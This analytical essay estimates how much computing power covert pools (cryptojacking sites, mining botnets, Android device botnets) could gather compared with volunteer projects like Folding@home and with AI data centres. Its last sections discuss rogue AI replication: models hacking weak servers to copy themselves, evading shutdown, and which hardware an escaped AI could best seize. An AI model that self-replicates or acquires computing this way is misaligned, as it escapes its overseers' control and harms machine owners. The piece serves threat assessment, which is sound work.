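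Security companies also blocked the scripts. Symantec reported blocking about 16 million cryptojacking attempts in 2017 and 69 million in 2018.

Coinhive closed on 8 March 2019, after about 18 months, because mining earned too little. It said the project "isn't economically viable anymore". *On legitimate mining of cryptocurrency in the browser* (Venskutonis, Hao and Collison, 2018) estimated that a site earned about 46 times less from mining than from advertising. Varlioglu and colleagues cite a more favourable estimate, that mining earns more than advertising once a visitor stays longer than about five and a half minutes, but few ordinary web pages keep people that long. Monero's price had also fallen by as much as 85% in a year by early 2019.

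Varlioglu and colleagues then rechecked 2,770 sites that an earlier study had found mining. Only 24, about 1%, were still doing so. Of 500 they examined more closely, 344 had no mining script, 92 had gone offline, 58 were still trying to reach Coinhive's defunct servers and six used another service. By searching for the scripts that remained in use, they found 632 mining sites in all. Thousands of website owners and intruders had relied on one company, and its closure stopped nearly all of their mining at once, much as Sony's update had emptied the PlayStation 3 pool.

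### Mining malware and its share of Monero

Malware, software that works against a computer's owner, can keep mining after the browser closes. For *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) collected 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019 and identified 1.2 million that mined cryptocurrency or supported mining. Many samples specified the account that would receive the coins. Mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and share the rewards, often publish what they have paid to each account, so the researchers could add up the earnings.

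The researchers grouped the accounts into 2,235 Monero campaigns, which had received about 741,000 coins over four and a half years. That was 4.37% of all the Monero in circulation, worth around $58 million at the prices on the payment dates. This total is a minimum, because some pools publish no payments and the researchers will have missed some malware.

The ten largest campaigns received 60% of the Monero coins, and one of them received 163,756, or 22% of the total. Another 2,013 campaigns earned fewer than 100 coins each, which is less than about $5,400 at the researchers' average price of $54. Dollar values are a poor guide to how much computing a campaign used, because Monero's price changed so much. One campaign earned 32,886 coins worth $53,000 when the pools paid them, while another received 23,300 worth about $2 million.

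Even the largest campaign may have used fairly few machines. After the researchers reported its accounts in 2018, a mining pool banned two of them and disclosed that the two had connected from 5,352 and 8,099 internet addresses. They had earned 363 and 1,284 coins, or about $4 and $9 per address at the average price. Addresses give only a rough count of computers, since several machines in an office may share one address and a home connection may use several over time. Another campaign connected from more than 13,000 addresses, and Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil considered it a medium-sized botnet.

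Changes to Monero did more damage to these campaigns than bans did. Its developers changed its hash function in April 2018, October 2018 and March 2019 to make specialised mining chips obsolete. Honest miners installed new software, but botnet operators had to update every infected computer. About 72% of campaigns had stopped by the first change, 89% by the second and 96% by the third. Some would have ended anyway, since 63% of campaigns lasted less than a year. A few may have recovered after the researchers finished collecting data in April 2019. Infected machines that missed an update could keep running at full load while earning their operators nothing.

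Antivirus software was less effective. Some campaigns earned millions of dollars over more than four years, and Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil think the industry gave them too little attention because it considered mining a minor threat. The largest campaign was still active in April 2019, although the payments it received had fallen considerably after the ban and the October 2018 change.

### Converting shares of Monero into processors

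Multiplying a share of Monero's mining by the network's total speed, then dividing by the speed of one machine, gives the number of computers needed to produce that share. *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining* reports that the whole network made about 462 million hashes a second in spring 2018. It assumes that a website visitor's computer makes 20 to 100 hashes a second in a browser. The researchers' own 2013 laptop reached 20.

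An installed program computes hashes faster than a script in a web page. The researchers used such a program on a powerful server to compute 61.5 million hashes in just under two days, or about 360 a second. The assumed rate in the table for an ordinary desktop processor is 100 to 250 a second.

| | Coinhive | Mining malware |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Monero | 1.18% | 4.37% |
| Hashes a second, all machines | 5.5 million | 20 million |
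| Hashes a second, one processor | 20–100 | 100–250 |
| Processors running nonstop | 55,000–275,000 | 80,000–200,000 |

The researchers' own range for Coinhive is slightly higher, at 58,000 to 292,000. Both columns assume that processors did all the work, but some mining malware also used graphics cards. Where it did, the number of computers would have been smaller.

The estimate for malware is less certain because 4.37% is malware's share of all coins ever mined, not of mining in spring 2018. If its share that spring was twice as large, so was the number of processors. The network was also much slower in its early years, when a few thousand computers could earn the same share.

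If each machine mines for only part of the day, more machines are needed. If the infected computers worked for eight hours a day, the malware total would be 240,000 to 600,000. For Coinhive, Varlioglu and colleagues put the number affected at over 10 million people a month. Each of them would have had to leave a mining page open for about four hours a month to match 55,000 processors running nonstop, and about 20 hours to match 275,000. Twenty hours seems too long for most visitors, so either the number of processors was probably towards the lower end or the number of visitors was well above 10 million.

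Coinhive's visitors mined about $150,000 of Monero a month, which by the same conversion is between 55 cents and $2.70 for each processor running nonstop. A computer that draws an extra 40 watts for a month uses about $4.40 of electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, so mining at that rate made sense only for people who did not pay for the electricity.

### Smominru and Retadup

Two mining botnets had far more machines than the campaigns whose addresses Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil could count. In January 2018 the security company Proofpoint reported that one of them, Smominru, had infected more than 526,000 Windows computers, most of them probably servers. It had mined about 8,900 Monero coins since May 2017 and was adding about 24 a day, then worth around $8,500. Each machine therefore earned about 1.6 cents a day, close to the 1.3 cents that ESEA's engineer had earned from gamers' graphics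 cards five years earlier.

This low figure suggests that most of the half-million machines were not mining at any given time, or were mining slowly. A few months later, Coinhive was mining about 45 coins a day, nearly twice as many as Smominru, with the equivalent of at most a few hundred thousand processors running nonstop. Proofpoint and its partners disrupted part of Smominru, but the botnet recovered. Guardicore, another security company, found that it had infected about 90,000 machines in August 2019 alone.

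Retadup ended more abruptly in July 2019, when the French gendarmerie, working with the antivirus company Avast, took control of the server in France that directed the botnet. The replacement server made each infected computer that connected to it delete the malware, and by late August it had cleaned more than 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America. According to Avast, most had only two or four processor cores, and over 85% had no separate antivirus program. Retadup had more than three times as many computers as Folding@home had graphics cards at its peak count of 280,000, but Retadup's computers were old and slow.

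The police could remove Retadup so quickly because every infected computer received its commands from one place. SETI@home and Folding@home also depended on a few central servers, which nobody was trying to seize.

### The largest botnets of 2025 and 2026

The botnets with the most devices now consist largely of cheap Android devices, routers and cameras. In July 2025 Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, which it said had compromised more than 10 million uncertified Android devices, mainly television boxes, tablets and projectors. Around the end of 2025, researchers estimated that another botnet, Kimwolf, had about 2 million devices, mostly television boxes. Estimates for Aisuru, made up largely of home routers, security cameras and video recorders, ranged from 300,000 to 4 million devices.

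The counts are hard to compare. In May 2024 the US Department of Justice announced the dismantling of 911 S5, a botnet of Windows computers, and linked it to 19 million internet addresses. That total covers several years, during which one home computer can use many addresses, so far fewer machines must have been working at once.

Operators of these botnets mainly sell the devices' internet connections. Customers pay to send traffic through a household's address, to fake clicks on advertisements or to overwhelm a website with requests. A television box works as well as a gaming computer for most of these purposes. Its owner is less likely to notice, because passing on a little traffic does not heat or slow the device as mining does. People who want to steal computing power have better targets than consumer machines, including poorly secured machine-learning servers.

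A television box has little computing power compared with a graphics card. A typical cheap model has four processor cores running at 1.5 gigahertz, so it would deliver roughly 6 gigaflops if a real program completed one floating-point operation per core in each clock cycle. Folding@home's scientists assumed 1,672 gigaflops for each graphics card in 2020, so matching one card would take about 280 boxes. If all 10 million devices in BadBox 2.0 were as fast as the typical box and worked at the same time, they would supply about 60 petaflops, as much as about 36,000 cards.

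Their real output would be lower. Many boxes have no fan and slow down when they get hot. They usually have 1 or 2 gigabytes of memory, too little for many jobs that a graphics card could do, including running a language model with 7 billion parameters, even at 4 bits per parameter. Many home routers are weaker still, with a few hundred megabytes of memory and processors without floating-point circuits, so they must emulate each floating-point operation with many simpler ones.

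## How much a covert pool could gather compared with the volunteers

BadBox 2.0 had about 36 times as many devices as Folding@home had graphics cards at its peak, but even with all its devices computing at once, it would have reached only about a ninth of Folding@home's native speed. Comparing pools therefore requires a common measure of speed as well as a count of machines.

### The cases on one scale

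The table gives each pool's speed in native petaflops. Mining does little or no floating-point arithmetic, so the mining rows estimate what the same hardware would have supplied if it had spent the same time on protein simulations. The estimates assume four cores per processor and use the speeds that Zimmerman and colleagues assumed for Folding@home, which were 0.0127 teraflops per core and 1.672 teraflops per graphics card.

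| Pool | Machines | Petaflops | Duration | Who agreed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SETI@home, 2020 | 140,000 computers | 0.6 | 21 years | Owners | The project stopped sending work |
| BOINC projects, 2018 | 858,000 computers | 23–27 | Since 2004 | Owners | Still running, but smaller |
| Folding@home on the PlayStation 3, September 2007 | 41,145 consoles | 1 | Over five years | Owners | Sony and the project retired the program |
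| Folding@home, spring 2020 | 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores | 530 | Weeks near the peak | Owners and some companies | Most newcomers left; the project still runs |
| SETI@home in the Higley school district | Up to 5,000 computers | 0.001–0.002 | Nine years | One administrator | The district investigated |
| ESEA's hidden mining | 14,000 computers | 0.07–0.4 | At least 19 days | Nobody | A subscriber found it |
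| Coinhive | Over 10 million visitors a month | 3–14 | 18 months | Website owners, but often not visitors | The company closed |
| Monero-mining malware, all campaigns | Unknown | 4–10 | Over four years | Nobody | Changes to Monero stopped most campaigns |
| Smominru, January 2018 | 526,000 computers | 0.6–1.5 | At least two years | Nobody | Still spreading in August 2019 |
| Retadup | 850,000 computers | Unknown | Until July 2019 | Nobody | Police took over its server |
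| BadBox 2.0 | Over 10 million devices | 60 if all computed | Active in 2025 | Nobody | Google sued its operators |

The figures for SETI@home and BOINC are estimates of the work their machines delivered, while Folding@home's 530 petaflops is its capacity during its three best days. If its volunteers' machines were available 60% of the time, as SETI@home's were in 2006, Folding@home delivered about 320 petaflops. The highest estimate for a covert pool that did computing work is 14 petaflops, for Coinhive, or about 4% of that.

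Smominru's earnings give an estimate of its speed. Coinhive's 45 coins a day were 1.18% of all Monero mining, so all miners together received about 3,800 coins a day. Smominru's 24 coins a day were therefore about 0.6% of the total, or roughly 3 million hashes a second at the network's speed in spring 2018. Reaching that speed would take 12,000 to 29,000 ordinary processors running nonstop, which is 2% to 6% of the number of computers that Proofpoint counted.

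The estimate is rough, because the network may have been faster in January than in spring, and some of the 526,000 computers had probably left the botnet by then. ESEA's pool had a similarly low yield. Its 14,000 computers produced as much as 40 to 250 graphics cards running nonstop, a number equal to 0.3% to 2% of the computers. Both operators wanted as many coins as possible but got only a small part of what their machines could produce.

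### One formula for volunteers and intruders

The same product gives the speed of either kind of pool:

*pool rate = machines reached × share enrolled × speed per machine × availability × software efficiency ÷ replication*

A volunteer project reaches the machines whose owners have heard of it, and an intruder reaches the machines it can get into. Software efficiency is the fraction of a machine's peak speed that the program achieves, and replication is the average number of times the pool runs each job.

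Consent has the largest effect on the share enrolled. Only 5% to 10% of people who learn about volunteer computing take part, according to Anderson, whereas an intruder can enrol nearly every computer it gets into, except those too weak for the job. But news coverage can reach hundreds of millions of people, while a particular intruder can break into only a minority of computers. The two kinds of pool have gathered similar numbers of computers. About 600,000 had returned work to Folding@home by 25 March 2020, compared with 526,000 infected by Smominru and 850,000 by Retadup.

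Volunteers' machines are much faster than average. In Anderson's 2018 census they were mainly modern, high-end computers, with 80 graphics cards for every 100 devices. Enthusiasts are more likely to join, and some buy equipment to take part. Computers that malware infects are often old or poorly maintained, as Retadup's were. An intruder could get faster machines by choosing its victims, as ESEA's engineer did when he used gamers' computers.

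A covert operator would also have to run jobs for less of the time than a volunteer project does, to keep the owner from noticing. BOINC lets owners choose how much of the time a job runs, and it can switch the job on and off repeatedly to keep the processor cool.

The gap in software efficiency may be smaller. AMD, ARM and Intel helped make Folding@home run faster on their chips, and SETI@home's volunteers rewrote its programs for particular graphics cards. An intruder would not get such help but could use the results, because GROMACS and OpenMM, the simulation programs that Folding@home builds on, are free to download. An intruder who needed a new program for an unusual job would have to tune it alone.

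A covert pool would still need to run some jobs more than once to catch hardware errors, even though it has no volunteers cheating for credit. Security researchers who find the program could also feed it false results. When an owner removes the malware, the operator loses that computer's unfinished jobs and has to run them again.

### An illustration with half a million infected computers

The following pool is hypothetical. Suppose that malware has infected 500,000 computers, about as many as Smominru had, and that a quarter of them have a graphics card that can do the work. At Folding@home's native speeds, the pool would have:

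- 125,000 graphics cards × 1.672 teraflops = 209 petaflops
- 500,000 processors × 4 cores × 0.0127 teraflops = 25 petaflops.

That makes 234 petaflops, or about 0.23 exaflops, while every machine is working. If the operator ran each one only a quarter of the time to avoid notice, the average would be 59 petaflops, or about 0.06 exaflops. The speeds per device were already well below the peak of a good card, so multiplying by a software efficiency factor would count the same loss twice. The calculation assumes the operator runs each job once.

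A graphics card that draws an extra 150 watts for a quarter of the year uses about 330 extra kilowatt-hours, which would cost its owner about $49, or $4 a month, at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. Few people would notice that on an electricity bill. Noise, heat and slow games are more likely to reveal the pool.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Value used | Range tried | Average speed (petaflops) |
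|---|---|---|---|
| Infected computers | 500,000 | 90,000–850,000 | 11–100 |
| Share with a usable graphics card | 25% | 5%–73% | 17–159 |
| Speed of each card (teraflops) | 1.672 | 1–6 | 38–194 |
| Fraction of time computing | 25% | 2%–60% | 5–141 |
| Software efficiency compared with Folding@home's | 100% | 50%–100% | 29–59 |
| Runs per accepted result | 1 | 1–2 | 29–59 |

The number of infected computers ranges from the 90,000 that Smominru infected in August 2019 to the 850,000 that Retadup infected. A share of 73% would match Folding@home's volunteers in March 2020. The top speed of 6 teraflops is 40% of the peak speed of an RTX 4060, a mid-priced card from 2023. The fraction of time ranges from the low end of the estimate for Smominru to the 60% that SETI@home's volunteers reached.

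The fraction of time matters most within these ranges, since it changes the result thirtyfold. The number of computers and the share with a usable card each change it about ninefold, while the two software assumptions only double it. If the fraction of time is 2% to 6%, as Smominru's earnings imply, the illustrative pool would average 5 to 14 petaflops, less than BOINC's volunteers supplied in 2018.

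The pool would supply about 0.05 petaflops if every assumption took its least favorable value, and 2.3 exaflops, about 50,000 times as much, if every assumption took its most favorable. Neither extreme is likely, partly because a favorable value for one assumption can make a favorable value for another less likely. A pool in which 73% of the machines had good graphics cards would consist largely of gamers' computers, and gamers notice when something slows their games. Old office computers are easier to use unnoticed, but they have little computing power.

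An operator could also give up hiding and run every machine at full speed until someone stopped it. In ten days at 0.23 exaflops, the illustrative pool would perform 2 × 10^23 operations. Running only a quarter of the time, it would need 40 days to do the same, so hiding yields more computation only if it makes the pool last more than four times as long. Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant, but most of the illustrative pool would be in homes, where there may be nobody looking for intrusions.

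### Whether the 2020 peak is an upper bound

Folding@home's record is an obvious ceiling for what consumer machines can supply, and Epoch AI used it as one of three guides to how far training over the internet could grow. Volunteers motivated by a global emergency reached only 0.53 native exaflops, so a pool that has to hide might be expected to gather less.

Conditions for volunteer computing were unusually good in 2020. Owners left their machines on and paid the costs, and companies lent servers and publicity. An intruder running a covert pool will have none of this help.

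The history of covert computing also supports the idea of a limit on how much a covert pool could gather. Hidden mining paid its operators for each hash, many people tried it for years, and some ran botnets with as many computers as Folding@home had at its peak. Yet the largest estimate for any of these operations is about 14 petaflops. If it were easy to gather hundreds of petaflops from other people's computers, somebody would probably have done it for the money.

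However, that evidence doesn't cover operators who want the computing itself. They would choose different machines and might accept more risk. Monero mining suited ordinary processors, so operators had less reason to look for computers with fast graphics cards, which supplied nearly 90% of Folding@home's native speed. Botnet operators could also make money more quietly by selling the use of infected computers' internet connections.

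The larger objection is that Folding@home used very little of the world's hardware. Its million users, a cumulative count, equalled about 0.05% of the more than 2 billion desktop and laptop computers in Anderson's 2018 estimate. The roughly 600,000 computers that had returned work by 25 March 2020 equalled 0.03%. The share was so low because few people heard about the project and chose to join. Malware doesn't need the owner's consent, so Folding@home's record can't show how many machines malware might reach.

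Anderson's estimate of hundreds of exaflops was too high, but a more cautious estimate is still large. One percent of the world's computers is 20 million. Running a quarter of the time at the illustration's speeds, they would average 2.3 exaflops. If only 5% of them had a usable graphics card, they would still average 0.67 exaflops, about twice what Folding@home's volunteers probably delivered.

Graphics cards have also become faster. If the 280,000 cards of 2020 had each delivered 6 teraflops, the estimate used above for an RTX 4060, they would have supplied 1.7 native exaflops, over three times the whole pool's figure. The 2020 peak is therefore not an upper bound, even for a volunteer pool of the same size today. Payment has also attracted far more hardware than volunteering did. At their peak in 2022, Ethereum's miners made about 10^15 hashes a second, which would take roughly 10 million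 graphics cards making 100 million hashes a second each. However, many of the cards were in warehouses, and some miners used specialised chips instead.

Coerced pools also weaken the claim, because nobody has to persuade or deceive their users one at a time. If a software company installed a program on 100 million computers through its next update, and those computers matched the illustration's machines and worked a tenth of the time, they would supply 4.7 exaflops. Users would eventually notice, and the company would face lawsuits and regulators, so it has strong reasons not to try.

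The 2020 peak is thus the most computing power anyone has gathered by persuading people without paying them. A larger or better-equipped pool could exceed it, but a covert operator would find it hard to reach. To match the 0.32 exaflops that the volunteers probably delivered, an operator would need 2.7 million computers like those in the illustration if they worked a quarter of the time, or 11 million to 34 million if they worked as little as Smominru's. Botnets of televisions and routers have reached 10 million devices partly because each device does so little that its owner has no reason to suspect it. A pool that made 10 million computers run hot would produce millions of complaints, and antivirus companies need only one sample of the program to start removing it from all the computers.

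### Comparison with data centres

NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, has a peak single-precision speed of 67 teraflops. Folding@home's 0.53 native exaflops equals the peak of about 7,900 H100s. Colossus, the data centre Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, had about 200,000 chips in March 2025. Even if each of those chips was only as fast as an H100, Folding@home, the largest volunteer pool in history, had about 4% of Colossus's single-precision speed.

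Data centres' lead has grown since then. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a one-gigawatt site could power roughly 700,000 of them. AI companies planned several sites of that size for 2026. Folding@home's peak would be about 1% of one such site's computing capacity, and less if the site used newer chips, which do more work for the same electricity.

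The volunteers compare somewhat better on delivered speed than on peak speed, since the speed assumed for their cards may already allow for the program's inefficiency. If H100s reached only 40% of their peak on the same job, matching the volunteers would take almost 20,000 of them, about 10% of Colossus. But the volunteers' machines were off or busy for part of the day, while a data centre runs almost continuously.

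The same FLOPS are much less useful for AI work. AI programs mostly use shorter numbers, and an H100 reaches about 990 teraflops with 16-bit numbers, 15 times its single-precision speed. A GTX 980 is no faster with 16-bit numbers. If Folding@home's cards in 2020 had all been of that generation, the project would have matched only about 540 H100s at 16-bit arithmetic, or 0.3% of Colossus. The real pool would have done better, because NVIDIA's consumer cards since 2018 have had circuits for short numbers. Data-centre chips also have the memory and fast links needed to train a large model.

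Operation counts still provide a way to compare the pools with AI training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

| Pool | Total operations | Share of GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|
| Folding@home on the PlayStation 3, 2007–2012 | about 9 × 10^21 | 0.04% |
| Coinhive's visitors over 18 months | 1.3–6.6 × 10^23 | 0.6%–3% |
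| SETI@home, 1999–2020 | about 6 × 10^23 | 3% |
| Folding@home for 30 days at 320 petaflops | 8 × 10^23 | 4% |
| Illustrative covert pool for a year at 59 petaflops | 1.8 × 10^24 | 9% |

The Coinhive figures convert hashes into floating-point operations as before, so they describe what the processors could have done instead of mining. Training runs have grown since GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, nearly 300 times as many as the illustrative pool would perform in a year. The pool would also need more operations than a data centre to train an equally good model, because synchronising rarely makes training less efficient.

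A FLOP on a home computer is about as useful as one in a data centre for jobs that split into separate units, such as protein simulations or short answers from a small language model.

The same amount of computing can also be rented. With its machines running a quarter of the time, the illustrative pool averages the peak performance of about 870 H100s. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of two H100s from cloud providers at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, 870 of them would cost $19 million to $31 million a year. That is a large sum for most criminals, but it pays for machines that stay on, have more memory and don't depend on half a million owners failing to notice.

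### What a rogue AI could obtain

Estimates of how much computing an AI system could gather by itself come mostly from work on rogue replication, in which a system copies itself onto machines that its developers don't control. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, set out this threat model in 2024, describing agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

AI companies have since given replication less weight in their safety rules, according to Air and colleagues. Anthropic's policy first listed replication as a trigger for stricter security, made it a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for that security level in 2026. OpenAI moved it from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer delays a release.

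Air and colleagues, who work at the research group Palisade, showed that several openly available models could break into deliberately weak test servers and set up working copies of themselves there. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy made another within an hour, there would be a million within 20 hours, so the number of suitable machines would soon limit such a pool more than copying speed.

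The models need a lot of memory. The largest open model in these tests has 122 billion parameters, takes up about 119 gigabytes on disk and ran on two H100s. The smaller ones ran on a single A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, an older data-centre chip. Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have such chips, and they think the main obstacle is likely to be finding ones that are also open to attack. They did not test that step, because they told the AI which server to enter. Their test servers also lacked the defences that real ones usually have, so the success rates are weak evidence of how many machines an AI would reach outside a laboratory.

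The model used in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) needs a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which rules out nearly all consumer cards. To gauge how many such chips exist, the paper estimates from NVIDIA's revenue and chip prices that 15 million to 20 million data-centre graphics processors shipped over four years.

This estimate is probably too high. The paper gives total data-centre revenue for the four years as about $472 billion, but the figures in NVIDIA's annual reports add up to about $371 billion. At $25,000 to $40,000 a chip, the lower total would buy 9 million to 15 million chips. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue also includes networking equipment, and some of the chips it sells have much less than 80 gigabytes of memory. Even 9 million H100s would have a combined single-precision peak of 600 exaflops, more than a thousand times Folding@home's native peak. But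 most of them are in the data centres of large companies that monitor what runs on them and would notice if a chip began doing someone else's work.

The number of chips an AI could take over is much harder to estimate than the number that exist. If it gained control of one in 10,000 of those 9 million, it would have 900, with about the same single-precision speed as half a million infected home computers working a quarter of the time. The 900 chips would be far more useful for running AI models. This suggests that a rogue AI that wanted computing power would do better to look for poorly guarded servers than for home computers.

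Consumer machines could become more attractive as small models improve. Air and colleagues note that the two smaller models that succeeded, with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters, are within the 40 billion that Epoch AI considers feasible on the best consumer card, the RTX 5090. They did not run the models on such a card. At 4 bits per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter model would need 13.5 gigabytes plus working memory, so it would require a card with at least 16 gigabytes.

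If a tenth of the graphics cards in the illustrative pool had that much memory, 12,500 of them could each hold a copy. Working a quarter of the time, they would equal about 3,100 copies running nonstop. The one-tenth share is a guess. A few dozen data-centre chips could produce as much text if each served about a hundred copies at once, but 3,100 copies could still do a lot of work that doesn't require a strong model. A variation on *AI 2027* published on the AI Alignment Forum, in which self-replicating systems spread from mid-2026, includes a forecast of the number of rogue AIs. Any such number depends as much on the size of the model as on the computing available, since one copy of the 122-billion-parameter model needs as much hardware as several copies of a smaller one.

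Some people who build AI products doubt that home computers matter much yet. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports interviews about how outsiders might detect an AI that has escaped control. One software engineer called the reasoning of models that run on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 "extremely limited", and several other interviewees also doubted that such hardware posed a threat in the near term. The engineer expected rising prices to push advanced AI further into central data centres, and said that memory prices had tripled between 2024 and early 2026.

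These are opinions from a small number of people, and open models have improved quickly. Palisade's smaller models succeeded in early 2026 at a task that leading commercial models from mid-2025 rarely or never completed. The interviewees' point about location is stronger, because an AI that relies on one of the most capable models, which only a few companies run, has to send its requests to those companies' servers wherever its own program is. Thousands of home computers might give it hiding places or internet connections, but they would not supply its reasoning. One interviewee considered watching for traffic to those servers the most reliable way to detect such an AI.

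Human criminals would also compete for the same machines. If a model good enough for profitable crime ran on gamers' graphics cards, criminals could download it too, and they already run botnets. Two decades ago, rival versions of the Bymer worm replaced one another's settings on the same computers. An AI that arrived later might find that criminals had already taken the best cards, or that owners and antivirus companies had begun to protect them.

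A small pool can be enough to do harm. *Small models, big threats* (2026) estimated the computing needed for several kinds of AI-assisted misuse, including deepfakes, scam voicemails made with cloned voices, and networks of fake social media accounts. The estimates came from many simulations that varied the size of the model and the amount of output. Ten V100s, which are data-centre chips from 2017, exceeded the upper estimate for every campaign in the paper, and they cost a few thousand dollars in total second-hand.

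Ten V100s have a combined single-precision peak of about 0.16 petaflops, roughly 0.25% of the illustrative pool's quarter-time average. Someone who wanted to run one of these campaigns could buy the chips and would not need to infect anyone's computer. A covert pool's potential size matters more for work that grows with the computing available, such as running thousands of copies of a model at once.
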